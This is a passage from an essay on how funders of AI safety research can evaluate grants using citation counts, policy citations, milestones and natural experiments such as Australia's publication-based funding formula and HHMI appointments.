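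Even a three-year window is longer than most funders can wait. If the interpretability group publishes its main paper 18 months after receiving its grant, three years of citations will not be available until four and a half years after payment. A renewal decision at 24 months would rest on six months of citations, many of them from people who already knew the team.

### Predicting clinical use

The best case for an early indicator of use comes from biomedicine. Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, trained a machine-learning system to predict whether a clinical trial or clinical guideline would ever cite a given paper. Besides counting citations, the system used information on whether the paper and the work citing it dealt with people, animals, or molecules and cells. Two years of data after publication were enough for an accuracy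 of 84% and an F1 score of 0.56. (The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases found, and runs from 0 to 1.)

The 84% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The two figures imply that, out of 100 papers, the system correctly picked about 10 that went on to have a clinical citation, correctly ruled out about 74, and got about 16 wrong. If the errors split evenly between false positives and misses, about 18 of the 100 papers eventually had a clinical citation, and always answering "no" would have been right about 82 times.

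The system is more useful for choosing papers than its small lead over that rule suggests. On the same assumption, about 56% of the papers it picked had a later clinical citation, compared with 18% of all papers. Selecting by the prediction would therefore work about three times as well as selecting at random, but would miss around 44% of the papers that later had a clinical citation. Both figures are close to those for the invented sign in the portfolio of 1,000 grants.

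A funder of AI safety research could try something similar by predicting which papers AI companies will cite in their system cards. As Hutchins and colleagues found in biomedicine, it probably helps to know who cites a paper as well as how many do. Ten early citations from engineers who build safeguards may be better evidence of future use than a hundred from students writing surveys. But biomedicine has decades of trials and guidelines to learn from and an indexing system that labels papers by subject, while system cards go back only a few years and come from only a handful of companies.

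### Citations to AI safety research

Researchers have started to compare citations with other measures of quality in AI safety. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models or defences. The sample included every benchmark from November 2022 to November 2024 that the researchers could find on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination (confident false statements).

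Two testers tried to run each benchmark's code on a dedicated server, allowing up to four hours for set-up and repairs. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without modification. The researchers also scored the code automatically for style, complexity and ease of maintenance, and compared the results with citations per day since release.

Citations correlated most strongly with the h-index of a paper's most prominent author (a measure of how many well-cited papers that person has written), which had a rank correlation of 0.71 with citations per day. Benchmarks with code that ran as released had more citations than those with no accessible code, but those with code that needed repairs had no clear advantage. None of the automatic quality scores was significantly related to citations.

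That last result is weaker than it looks, because with only 27 public repositories, even a single test would often miss a correlation below about 0.4, and the researchers rightly required stronger evidence because they ran many tests. Tidy code is also a small part of what makes a benchmark good, since a benchmark with messy code may measure something more important than a tidy one does. Prominent authors may well choose better questions, in which case their citations are partly deserved. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate reputation from quality.

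Still, if much of a citation count reflects who the authors are, it tells a funder little that the funder didn't know when it read the application. A high count also doesn't guarantee that results on a benchmark are comparable. When the code doesn't run, each team fixes it in its own way, so scores reported for the same benchmark in two papers may come from different tests. Citations per day had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the rate at which a benchmark's code gained stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. These two common proxies for adoption would therefore often rank the same benchmarks differently.

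Citations also depend heavily on where the authors work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The study classed 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Across all the generative AI papers, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, after dividing the credit for joint papers by the number of authors.

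The data understate the lead. They omit one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total of 17,709 citations for all generative AI research by nearly three quarters. The main database also held no papers from Anthropic, one of the most cited producers of safety work, so the researchers had to collect them from the company's website.

The gap probably reflects, in part, better work done with more computing power and access to the strongest models. It may also partly reflect the fame of the products that the papers describe. A university group that starts working with a company could see its citations jump for either reason. Strauss and colleagues left out independent nonprofits, which receive many AI safety grants, so a funder can't use their figures to estimate how many citations to expect from such a group. The gap is still a reason to compare a grantee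 with similar groups rather than with the field's most cited papers, most of which it had no realistic chance of matching.

### What Overton counts as policy

For work aimed at governments, the nearest equivalent to an academic citation count comes from Overton, a company that collects policy documents from the web and extracts their references. Adie, Hart and Shamash (2026), who all work at Overton, report in *Characterising the policy landscape* that by 2026 its database held more than 21 million documents from over 2,600 sources.

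Overton's *Three things we've learned about policy citations* defines a policy document broadly, as anything written by policymakers or primarily for them. This includes white papers, draft bills, parliamentary transcripts, clinical guidelines, central bank working papers, and briefs from think tanks and campaigning organisations.

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million policy documents. The software could identify references to research in only 7.7% of them. The last column below is derived from the other two.

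| Source | Share of all documents | Share that cite research | Share of the documents that cite research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% | 52% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% | 22% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% | 24% |
| Other | 0.3% | 68.3% | 3% |

Think tanks write 6% of the documents but about a quarter of those that cite research. This is a particular problem for a funder that supports both researchers and policy institutes. If it pays one grantee to study AI licensing and another to write briefs about it, the briefs will probably cite the study, and Overton will count those citations as policy citations even if no official has read the study or the briefs.

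Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx (2015) argued in *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact* that reports summarizing the literature for policymakers are only a preliminary stage, and that real impact on politics shows up only in government documents. By that standard, a citation in the International AI Safety Report would not count as influence on policy. The rule seems too strict, since officials may well rely on such a report without going back to its sources, but it would stop a funder from counting briefs it had paid for as evidence of impact.

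The software also misses references. It finds them by looking for details such as the title and year, then searches a registry of scholarly works for a matching digital identifier. It therefore misses work without an identifier, including a good deal of AI safety research that appears only on company websites and online forums. Local sources and references in non-Western styles are also harder to match. Of the policy documents, 40% come from the United States and 67% are in English. Governments also prefer research from nearby. By Overton's count, the 25 institutions that the US government cites most are all American. A comparison between an institute in Washington and one in Nairobi would therefore partly reflect their locations.

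### A rare and slow sign

Most papers never appear in a policy document, though the share that do varies by field and by who counts them. The first two rows below use figures from Altmetric, another company that tracks mentions of research outside academia, and come from earlier studies that Murat and colleagues review. The other rows come from *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) or are based on its counts.

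| Papers | Database | Share with at least one policy citation |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014, all fields | Altmetric | 0.32% |
| 2012–2018, all fields | Altmetric | 1.12% |
| 2010–2019, all fields | Overton | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019, social sciences and humanities | Overton | 12.3% |
| 2010–2019, mathematics and computer science | Overton | 0.93% |
| 2010–2019, conference papers | Overton | 0.43% |

The last two rows are the closest to technical AI safety, since computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. The figures cover a period when few governments paid attention to AI, so the rate for current safety research is probably higher.

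Suppose a group publishes ten papers, each with an independent 0.93% chance of a policy citation. The group has about a 9% chance of getting at least one. A second group, whose ten papers are each five times as likely to get one, has about a 38% chance. A policy citation is therefore some evidence that a group is influential, but a funder that dropped every group without one would lose about 62% of influential groups like the second.

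Waiting longer reveals more policy citations, but they accumulate slowly. When Fang and colleagues took their data from Overton in June 2020, policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 but only 1.8% of those from 2018 and 0.8% of those from 2019. If the 2018 papers go on to match those from 2010, a funder deciding after roughly two years would see only about 28% of the papers that will have a policy citation within ten years.

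Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, measured the delay backward from policy documents and found that the research they cited was about ten years old on average. That average includes older works that policymakers had already cited many times, so it doesn't show how long a typical paper takes to receive its first policy citation. Citations to papers from 2005 peaked after seven years, those to papers from 2010 after four, and those to papers from 2015 after two. Policymakers may have begun citing research sooner, but the database was also growing, which makes recent citations look more common.

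The delay between publication and policy citation can almost disappear in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies cited papers that were only days old. AI policy also seems to be faster than average, since the International AI Safety Report cited company documents from the year before. So a policy citation might arrive in time for a grant renewal decision if the subject is already on the political agenda. Research on a problem that governments haven't noticed yet would have no policy citations by then, even if it turns out to matter more.

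### Comparison with expert ratings

A rare and slow indicator could still be valid, and this can be checked using British universities. In 2014 the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps determine each university's public funding, asked universities for case studies of research that had made a difference outside academia. Expert panels rated each case from one to four stars. Szomszor and Adie looked up the papers underlying 6,637 of these case studies in Overton. Adie founded Overton, and its owner paid for the research.

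The ratings of individual case studies are secret, so the analysis used whole departments. For each university and field, it compared the share of case studies rated four stars with the share of papers whose policy citations put them in the top 10% for their subject and year. The correlation was 0.52 in economics, 0.46 in education, 0.27 in computer science, 0.07 in politics and international studies, and −0.20 in public health. The last two cannot be distinguished from zero. At this threshold, the correlation was statistically significant in 10 of 36 fields. Moving the threshold to the top 1% or the top 25% changed which fields had a significant correlation.

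The weak results in politics and public health are surprising, because influence on government is an obvious route to impact in those fields. But they may understate how well policy citations track policy influence. Much of the impact that the panels rewarded, such as new products or public exhibitions, had nothing to do with policy, and a keyword search found only 406 case studies that explicitly mentioned policy outcomes or policy influence. Universities had also chosen their best cases, which left less variation to explain. Even so, a funder can't assume that the correlation in economics holds for AI governance.

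Szomszor and Adie also compared Overton's counts with what researchers on 67,702 publicly funded projects had told their funders about their influence on policy. The overall correlation was 0.42, and only about 7% of the projects reported any such influence. The correlation was 0.98 in mechanical engineering and 0.76 in drama and theatre studies, but below 0.3 in 39 other subjects. These subject-level figures are hard to believe because, when most projects score zero, one or two with very high counts can produce a near-perfect correlation. Both sources also record visible influence, so they may both miss private conversations in which an adviser changes a minister's mind.

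### Token and hidden citations

In LSE Impact's *What policy citations “do” and “do not” reveal about the societal impact*, Marion Poetz and her co-authors warn that people often mistake policy citations for impact on society. Their evidence comes from clinical guidelines for diabetes, which Distel, Grimpe and Poetz analysed in *From Evidence to Impact* (2026).

One study used software to compare each guideline's formal references with its text. It found many "token citations", which are formal references to studies the text never credits, and many "hidden citations", where the text credits research but doesn't formally reference it. The researchers then compared both kinds with academic citation counts and with expert ratings of how much each piece of research had affected patients and their carers. Hidden citations were associated with impact on patients, while token citations were associated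 with scientific impact.

A database that counts formal references will include token citations, which in this case were associated with academic fame, and miss hidden ones, which were associated with real effects. A funder that adds policy citations to academic citations as a second, independent indicator may therefore be counting the same reputation twice.

Interviews with senior guideline writers help explain why. They had to balance scientific rigour against practical demands, adapt recommendations to local conditions and deal with organisational politics, and some preferred certain kinds of study. A study's effect on patients therefore depended on the writers' decisions as well as on the quality of the research or the researchers' efforts to promote it.

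The clinical prediction system counts a citation in a guideline as a success, so these findings mean that some of the papers it correctly picked may have been token citations. Diabetes guidelines are a narrow base for conclusions about AI policy, where there is less settled evidence and more political conflict. Token citations could be even more common there, because ministers want to show that they have consulted experts.

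### Cause and the direction of influence

Publication and policy records show which kinds of work later attract attention, how long that takes and which sources a database covers. It is much harder to learn from them what a funder should do, because studies can reach conflicting results. *Societal and scientific impact of policy research* (Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González, 2024) analysed nearly 125,000 articles from 434 policy journals and found that news mentions predicted policy citations better than academic citations did. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) found that academic citations had the strongest positive association.

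Even if the first result is right, a funder that pays for press officers might not increase its research's influence on policy. A topic that is already in the news attracts both journalists and officials, so officials might have found the paper without the coverage. In that case, paying for publicity would raise news mentions without changing policy, as in causal Goodhart. If academic citations matter more, the same doubt applies to them, and researchers can also inflate them on purpose.

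Working backwards from a policy also doesn't show whether research influenced it. Dorta-González and colleagues describe an earlier study that traced the research mentioned in 86 policy documents on childhood obesity in New South Wales. The mentions were not enough to prove that the research had affected the policies. Officials sometimes decide first and look for references afterwards, and the finished document looks much the same as if the research had guided them. A funder would learn more by comparing successive drafts, or by asking the officials what they would have written without the research.

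The strongest evidence about a grant's effect would come from comparing grantees with applicants who narrowly missed out. Publication and policy databases could supply outcomes for both groups cheaply, which may be their best use. The comparison would show whether the money led to more citations than the rejected applicants earned, counting any they earned with another funder's support.

Citation counts don't show whether a paper's influence was good. Dorta-González and colleagues describe a study of evidence reviews from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which found that the reviews' quality made no significant difference to whether policy documents cited them. In AI safety, the code for one widely cited jailbreak benchmark included hundreds of successful jailbreaks and the harmful answers they produced, with no warning about their use. Defenders and attackers can both learn from such a collection,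 and the citation count doesn't show which group learns more. Similarly, if fifty government documents cited a paper on licensing AI developers, some to support licensing and others to reject it, Overton would count fifty citations.

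## Natural experiments with funding tied to indicators and milestones

Publication and citation counts can measure something different once money depends on them. Several governments have tied university funding or academic promotion to these counts, so researchers can compare how scientists behaved before and after the change. They can also compare scientists whose funders gave them years of freedom with scientists who had to show results sooner. These comparisons are weaker evidence than randomized trials, because other things changed at the same time or the funders chose different people. But they show how scientists behave when they know what a funder is counting.

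### Australia pays by the paper

Besides competitive grants, Australian universities received a block grant for their running costs. The government set aside about 5% of it for research and, from the start of the 1990s, divided this money by formula. At first the formula counted only the money universities raised from outside. In 1995 the government added student numbers and publications, using lists universities had supplied since 1993. After an audit of the early lists, the formula counted four kinds of publication. A book earned five units, and a book chapter, a refereed conference paper or a refereed article earned one. Articles earned the same whether they appeared in *Nature* or in a rarely cited journal.

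Linda Butler, who studied publication data at the Australian National University, calculated in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004) that a unit was worth A$761 in 1996 and A$1,089 in 2000. Its value rose to A$3,307 in 2002, after the government began to distribute much more of its research money by formula.

To see how universities responded, she sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index into quartiles by average citations per paper, then tracked Australian universities' share of the papers in each quartile.

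| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quartile | −2% | +28% |
| Second quartile | −8% | +15% |
| Third quartile | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quartile | −4% | +100% |

The universities' share of papers in the least cited journals barely changed in the 1980s and then doubled. Growth was fastest in the bottom quartile of journals in every broad field except medicine, where it was slightly faster in the third quartile.

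Butler had several reasons to blame the formula. Hospitals, government agencies and CSIRO, the national research organisation, were not subject to it, and none showed a similar turning point around 1990. Reforms in 1988 had turned many colleges and institutes of technology into universities, but these new universities produced less than a third of the extra papers. Staff numbers grew no faster than before. The older universities also followed the pattern. Adelaide's share of papers in the top quartile rose by 23%, while its share in the bottom quartile rose by 206%.

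The payments had a surprisingly large effect, since A$1,089 pays for very little research. Central Queensland University told a government review that compiling and checking its list cost more than the list brought in. The money may have mattered less than how universities used the counts. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) noted that universities also distributed funds internally by the number of papers. A researcher whose department's budget depended on the count had a reason to publish more, even if the university's total gain was small. A foundation's interest in paper counts could have a similar effect if the directors of the groups it funds start using the counts to judge their staff.

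### The dispute over quality

Butler's 2003 paper also claimed that the impact of Australian research had declined. Among 11 rich countries, Australia fell from sixth place for citation impact in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom repeated the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017) and came to the opposite conclusion. In their data, Australia's share of output and the quality of its research both improved, so total impact rose greatly. They wrote that if paying for output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

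The timing is a problem for Butler's claim. Australia had fallen to tenth place by 1993, the year universities began to report their publications and two years before publications entered the formula. The formula can't have caused that fall unless universities responded before it changed. In the exchange that followed the 2017 paper, Butler and the policy researcher Diana Hicks pointed out that universities can anticipate an incentive. That is plausible, and Butler's original paper had blamed a wider culture of evaluation, including changes that two universities made to their research management in the late 1980s. But a cause with no definite starting date is hard to test, because almost any change around 1990 would fit it.

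Part of the disagreement comes from conflating average and total impact. Suppose a country publishes 25 papers in each quartile, with an average of 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations per paper from the top quartile to the bottom. It has 100 papers and 375 citations. If its papers then increase by the percentages in the right-hand column of the table, it has about 150 papers and 499 citations. Total citations have risen by 33%, which one side could call a success, but citations per paper have fallen by 11%, from 3.75 to 3.33, which the other could call a decline.

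The rest of the disagreement is real, because van den Besselaar and colleagues say that citations per paper also rose. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, suggest that the answer depends on how one measures quality. They studied Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Over the usual range, regions published more papers per researcher when their papers had more citations than is normal for the field, which fits van den Besselaar's side. They published fewer when a larger share of their papers appeared in top-quartile journals, which fits Butler's. These associations between regions don't show what a funding formula does, but they do show that two respectable measures of quality can have opposite relationships with output in the same data. Gareev and Peker also report that Ben Martin, who tried to reconcile the two sides in *When social scientists disagree*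 (2017), thought van den Besselaar and his colleagues had somewhat overstated what Butler claimed.

The drawback of a longer time series is that the database changes. Stahlschmidt and Hinze (2018), in *The dynamically changing publication universe as a reference point*, recalculated the citation scores of 24 countries, including Australia, as if no Chinese papers existed. Chinese papers have long reference lists and often cite work from scientifically advanced countries. As the number of Chinese papers grew, a paper needed more citations to count as average, but the citations of most of the 24 countries rose even more, so their scores improved without any change in their own research. The effect was small in the 1990s and grew later, so it is a reason to discount some of the later rise in Australian citation scores but does little to explain the ranking in 1993. Output figures have a similar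 weakness. According to *Australian research output in Economics & Business* (2017), the Web of Science database added 52 Australian journals in 2008, which increased the country's recorded output regardless of whether researchers wrote more papers.

There is therefore good evidence that Australian universities published more after the government started counting publications, mainly in weak journals, but little good evidence on whether their research got worse. A hits-based funder would look first at the top quartile, where the universities' share rose by 28% after slipping by 2% in the previous period. If writing minor papers had crowded out the best work, that share should have fallen or at least grown slowly. Some commentators made this point when Butler released her data, and called the results good news. She replied that the government had meant to reward quality but was rewarding quantity,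 regardless of what happened to the best papers.

Journal data also can't rule out the loss that the multitask model predicts, because journal quartiles don't show which tests researchers skipped. In that model, the invented interpretability group stops testing its detector because tests don't count.

### Attempts to reward better papers

An obvious remedy is to pay more for papers in better journals. Norway did this. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation-based evaluation, describes a comparison with Australia by Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, who found no fall in impact or shift towards weaker journals after Norway introduced its formula. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) argues that the evidence in Schneider and his colleagues' article contradicts the conclusion that Norway's formula worked better. They later said they hadn't intended a causal claim.

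Spain has a similar history. From 1989 it paid salary bonuses to researchers who published in roughly the top third of journals in their subject, and Spanish output in international journals rose well above its earlier trend. Butler treated this as support for her view that researchers respond to such incentives. But Osuna and colleagues (2011) later compared participants in the scheme with non-participants and concluded that the rise couldn't be attributed to the bonus. Weighting by journal quality is still sensible for a funder that has to count papers, but neither country provides strong evidence that it works.

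Removing a bad indicator can also take a long time, because some grantees come to depend on it. In 1999 the Australian government proposed dropping publications from the formula because it thought counting them had probably increased their volume at the expense of quality. Publications were meant to account for 10% of each university's money under the largest scheme, but by then over half of the universities, especially the smaller ones, got a larger share than that from them, and one got more than 40%. The vice-chancellors' committee, which represented all 36 universities in the scheme, argued for keeping the count, and the government agreed.

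Australia's research block grant formulas included publication counts until 2017. The Australian Department of Education's *Review of Research Policy and Funding Arrangements* (2015), led by Ian Watt, proposed formulas based on research income and completed research degrees. The department announced in May 2016 that the government had accepted all of the review's recommendations. Creative Matters' *Student Completions And Research Income Drivers Of New Research Block Grant Arrangements* (2016) quotes the new method, confirming that it excludes publication counts.

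Research income is also an indicator, and universities can raise it by submitting more applications. Watt's formula therefore gave them a reason to encourage applications regardless of quality. This conflicted with his request that universities filter out weak proposals and revise any policies that encouraged staff to apply without regard to quality. He was already worried about low success rates and the effort wasted on failed applications.

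### Italy's citation rules

Researchers have less control over their citation counts than over their paper counts, because they can't write other people's reference lists, but they can cite themselves and each other. In 2011 Italy introduced rules that made important academic career steps depend on bibliometric indicators. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich looked for signs that Italian researchers had responded by citing themselves and each other more (*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, 2019).

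It is hard to prove that any one citation is strategic, because researchers have good reasons to cite their own earlier work and that of close colleagues. The three therefore used a country-level measure, which they explain in *How Bibliometrics Incentivize Self-Citation* (2020). A citation counts as a country self-citation if the citing and cited papers have authors from at least one country in common. "Inwardness" is the share of all citations to a country's papers that are country self-citations.

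Suppose Italian papers receive 1,000 citations, 200 of them from papers with an Italian author, so inwardness is 20%. If Italian researchers then add 100 references to compatriots' work that they would otherwise have left out, inwardness rises to 27% (300 out of 1,100) and Italian research appears to have 10% more influence.

Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with the other G10 countries, a group of rich economies, from 2000 to 2016. Italy's inwardness rose relative to theirs after the new rules, and Italy became the most inward European country in the group, overall and in a large majority of fields. Baccini and colleagues think the most likely explanation is widespread strategic citation, through self-citation and "citation clubs" whose members cite one another.

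The dates fit better than in Australia, since the change follows a rule with a known start. Some innocent causes could still contribute. If the rules led Italians to publish more, there would be more citing papers from Italy. More papers with authors from several countries would also raise the measure, because a citation counts if the two papers share even one country. But international collaboration has grown across the rich world, so it could explain why Italy diverged from the other countries only if it grew unusually fast there.

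A small field is probably more exposed to this kind of behaviour than a national university system. If a typical paper on detecting deceptive models has ten citations after two years, five friendly colleagues can raise its count by half by citing it once each, and each may sincerely think the paper deserves the citation. A funder can exclude citations by a team's own members, but would struggle to identify a citation club when most people in the field know each other and work on the same few problems.

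### When papers become cheap to write

In Australia and Italy, researchers responded to a reward. An indicator can also lose value because the outputs it counts become easier to produce, even if rewards stay the same and everyone is honest. Language models are now making papers easier to produce, which reduces their value as an indicator.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how researchers' output changed after they began writing with these models against the change among similar researchers who did not. The comparison used three large repositories of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Adoption was associated with a large rise in output in all three, ranging from 23.7% to 89.3% depending on the field and the researcher's background. The full dataset covered 2.1 million preprints, 28,000 peer review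 reports and 246 million online accesses to scientific documents.

The comparison accounts for lasting differences between people, such as some being more productive than others, but it accounts less well for when they start using a language model. A researcher who is about to write up several finished projects has a good reason to try one that month, and would have published more anyway. This could make the effect look larger than it is, though it seems unlikely to explain increases of this size across so many fields.

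Language models also reversed the relationship between complex writing and the quality of papers, which used to be positive. Kusumegi and colleagues describe an influx of manuscripts in elaborate language with little substance. A grants officer who reads fifty proposals in a week probably uses writing quality as a rough first filter, perhaps without meaning to, and that filter may now favour the wrong proposals.

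Papers become worse indicators when they take less effort to write, even if no one is dishonest. Suppose a group gets ten results a year, spread evenly in value between 0 and 10, and writes up only those whose value exceeds the effort of writing, measured in the same units. If writing takes 6 units of effort, the group publishes about four papers a year with an average value of 8. If a language model reduces the effort to 3, the group publishes about seven papers with an average value of 6.5.

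Output has risen by 75%, although the group has done the same research. Readers may well be better off, because the total value of the group's papers has risen from 32 to 45.5 units. But a funder that still values each paper at 8 units would credit the group with 56. The effort of writing a paper used to deter the group from publishing its weaker results, and the funder had been relying on that without noticing.

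Some groups adopt the models earlier or gain more from them, so the funder can't correct for easier writing just by lowering the value it assigns to each paper. A group that writes without the models would still publish four papers a year and look much less productive than an otherwise identical group that uses them and publishes seven.

When papers become easier to write, a shortage of them can also become a stronger warning. Suppose the early sign in the worked portfolio is three papers in the first year, and easier writing raises its frequency from 60% to 90% among hits and from 20% to 60% among other grants. The chance that a grant with three papers is a hit falls from 14% to about 7%, and the chance for a grant with fewer than three falls from 2.6% to 1.3%. A funder could still use paper counts to find groups in trouble after the counts had stopped being much use for finding the best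 ones.

The funder would naturally respond by relying on indicators that still take substantial effort to produce, such as an outside team's success in reproducing a result. Language models that can run experiments as well as write them up will make some of these easier to produce too, so the funder would need to regularly check how much effort each one takes.

### Scientists with longer horizons

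In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, appointed biomedical scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction freely. Its first review was fairly forgiving, and scientists who lost their appointment kept some funding while they wound down. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported a specific project, usually for three to five years. Applicants for renewal had to show results, and the money stopped if they failed. HHMI's terms were therefore much closer to the contract that best motivates exploration in Manso's model.

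Manso tested that idea with Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a reposted news story about the study, describes how they tracked the work of 73 HHMI scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 through 2006. Because HHMI chooses people who are already outstanding, they compared these scientists with 393 winners of competitive early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH grants, rather than with everyone on an NIH grant. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists before appointment, then compared how the two groups' work changed.

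Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the 1% most cited by 96%, so each paper became about 41% more likely to reach the top 1% (1.96 / 1.39). The HHMI scientists also published more papers that did worse than any they had published before their appointment, and their topics moved further from their earlier work. These changes are consistent with scientists taking more risks, and are hard to explain by extra money alone, which might have paid for more of the same work.

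HHMI's reviewers read the candidates' plans and knew their reputations, so they may have spotted scientists on the verge of a breakthrough that earlier publications did not reveal. Weighting on past records can't correct for that. The appointment also brings money, prestige and regular contact with other leading scientists, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from patience. Prestige alone seems to explain little of it. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) looked at papers that HHMI scientists had published before their appointment. The appointment couldn't have changed the quality of these papers, and they gained only a few extra citations afterwards, for a short time.

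The result may not carry over to AI safety, because the HHMI scientists had already run successful laboratories, whereas many safety grants go to people in their first research job. A funder has less reason to expect that five years of freedom will help someone who doesn't yet know how to choose a problem. HHMI also reviews its scientists and drops some of them, so the study supports slower and more forgiving evaluation but not the removal of evaluation altogether. In the news story, Azoulay said that the thing to reward is "future performance, not performance today".

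### A laboratory test of pay schemes

A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of patience from the effects of money and talent. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing a location, a recipe and a price. Notes from a previous manager described a reasonably profitable strategy in the business district. Participants could earn more by selling at the school, but only if they also changed the recipe and price, so their first attempts there were likely to go badly.

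Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to receive a fixed wage, half of their profits from all 20 rounds, or half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. By the final round, about 80% of those paid only for the last ten rounds were selling at the school, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for all 20 rounds. Participants who were paid for early profits had stayed with what the previous manager knew worked.

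Other participants faced dismissal halfway through if their early profits were too low. This threat reduced exploration, and a payment on dismissal restored some of it. Exit payments may therefore encourage exploration as well as prevent the manipulation in Laux's model, since people are more willing to try something new if they will not lose everything by failing. If so, the earlier estimate of what a funder could afford to pay teams whose funding it stops may be too low, because it counted only the gain from unmanipulated indicators.

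Contracts were assigned at random, so this result is much less open to doubt than the HHMI comparison. But the task is much further from research. Running the lemonade stand takes an hour, and everyone can see the profits from the last ten rounds, whereas a funder of AI safety work never sees the final result.

### Managers who revise milestones

These results favour patience, but long-term funding is expensive when most projects fail. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds high-risk energy technology for the US government, tries to limit the cost by managing projects closely. Its programme directors agree on technical milestones with each team, review progress every quarter, and can rewrite the milestones or end the project early.

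*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses ARPA-E's internal records to study how directors use these powers. Directors regularly changed milestones during projects, and they tended to cut the time or funding of projects with poor reviews. A milestone at ARPA-E is closer to a plan that the two sides keep revising than to the fixed test in the economic models. But the study had no similar set of projects that the agency left alone, so it can't show whether active management produced more successes or how many of the projects that lost funding would have recovered.

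The value of such revisions depends on how well the manager can judge a struggling project. In the staged portfolio, the funder stops 780 projects, including 20 hidden hits, and ends with a surplus of $824 million. Suppose managers may revise the milestone and continue some of these projects at $800,000 each. If they continue half of the hidden hits and 10% of the rest, they spend an extra $69 million on 86 projects and gain ten hits worth $400 million. The surplus rises to about $1,155 million, compared with $1,000 million from paying every grant in full.

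Managers who can't tell the difference would continue 10% of both groups, keeping only two more hits and adding about $18 million. That is still a small gain, because each hit is worth so much, but the funder would earn much more by paying everyone. Almost all the benefit comes from the managers' judgement. A funder can test this judgement by recording what its staff predict for each struggling project and tracking the results of a few projects it drops.

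A manager with discretion over a project's milestones may soften them to avoid admitting that choosing the project was a mistake, and a team that expects this has less reason to meet the original ones. ARPA-E also works on batteries, engines and other devices whose performance an engineer can measure every quarter, so a director can see that a battery stores less energy than planned and change the target accordingly. It is harder to know how to revise a milestone for a deception detector that works on small models but might not work on larger ones.

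The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to run part of its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, as a contest. In the machine-learning strand, several teams would first receive small grants to develop proposals, and one organisation would then receive £18 million. Because a team could do everything it promised and still lose to a rival, it would have a strong reason to make its proposal look better than the others and little reason to report early doubts.

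The US National Science Foundation announced its Tech Labs initiative in December 2025. The agency proposed to fund full-time teams with a good deal of independence, release money as they reached milestones, and expect them to produce more than papers and datasets. This avoids paying for papers just as they become easy to produce. Milestone funding suits some kinds of work much better than others, however. The interpretability group could accept a milestone for its detector, because a test on models the group had never seen would show whether the detector met it. A theory group would have to promise a result by a certain date, and it could safely promise only results it had already half finished.

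## Follow-ups of AI safety grants and fellowships

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, when few others paid for AI safety work, and specialized in small, speculative grants. In 2021 Nuño Sempere looked into what its grantees from November 2018 and April 2019 had done with the money. He was surprised that nobody, including the fund, had checked before.

### Grants with little to show online

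Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, rated 23 grants worth about $804,000. He left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

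Of the 17 grants Sempere could judge, 11 (65%) did at least as well as expected. The share for all 23 grants is between 48% and 74%, depending on how the other six turned out. Sempere put the success rate lower, at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the successful grants' share of the money. He found this rate disappointing but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in search of hits.

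The table compares each grant with what people expected of it, so it can't show whether the fund made any exceptionally valuable grants. It would look the same if one of the six best grants had produced nearly all the value.

Sempere spent little time on each grant. He searched Google and two online forums for the grantee's name and drew what conclusions he could. When he found nothing, he was at first inclined to think the project had failed. But he followed up on some of these grants and learned that some had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand.

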